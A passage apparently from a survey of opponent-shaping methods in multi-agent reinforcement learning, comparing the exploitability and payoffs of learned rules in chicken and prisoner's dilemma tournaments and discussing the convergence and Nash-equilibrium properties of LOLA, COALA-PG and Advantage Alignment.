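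Resisting exploitation can also lower a rule's payoff. In the tournament without SHAPER, a DUOS rule trained on chicken scored 2.11 per round, compared with 1.81 for the rule carried over from the prisoner's dilemma. It scored higher by giving way to aggressive opponents, but its exploitability was 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the carried-over rule.

None of these methods has a convergence theorem comparable to those for optimistic learning in monotone or harmonic games. With one shaper and an opponent whose learning rule never changes, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and COALA-PG's gradient estimate is provably correct on average. With two shapers, the meta-game becomes a general-sum game between independent learners. Lu and colleagues avoid LOLA's endless regress of players modelling each other, but they note that learning in the meta-game is unstable and depends strongly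 on where it starts.

According to Duque and colleagues' theorem for Advantage Alignment, the shaping term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium, so shaping does not push players away from one. LOLA does push them away in the Tandem game. The theorem does not show that players converge to an equilibrium. If both players follow deterministic strategies, the term vanishes because nothing unexpected happens, so every advantage is zero. The result is less clear for equilibria in which players randomise, since a lucky move by the opponent then gives a nonzero advantage. Mutual defection and tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria, so by this theorem shaping does not push players away from either.
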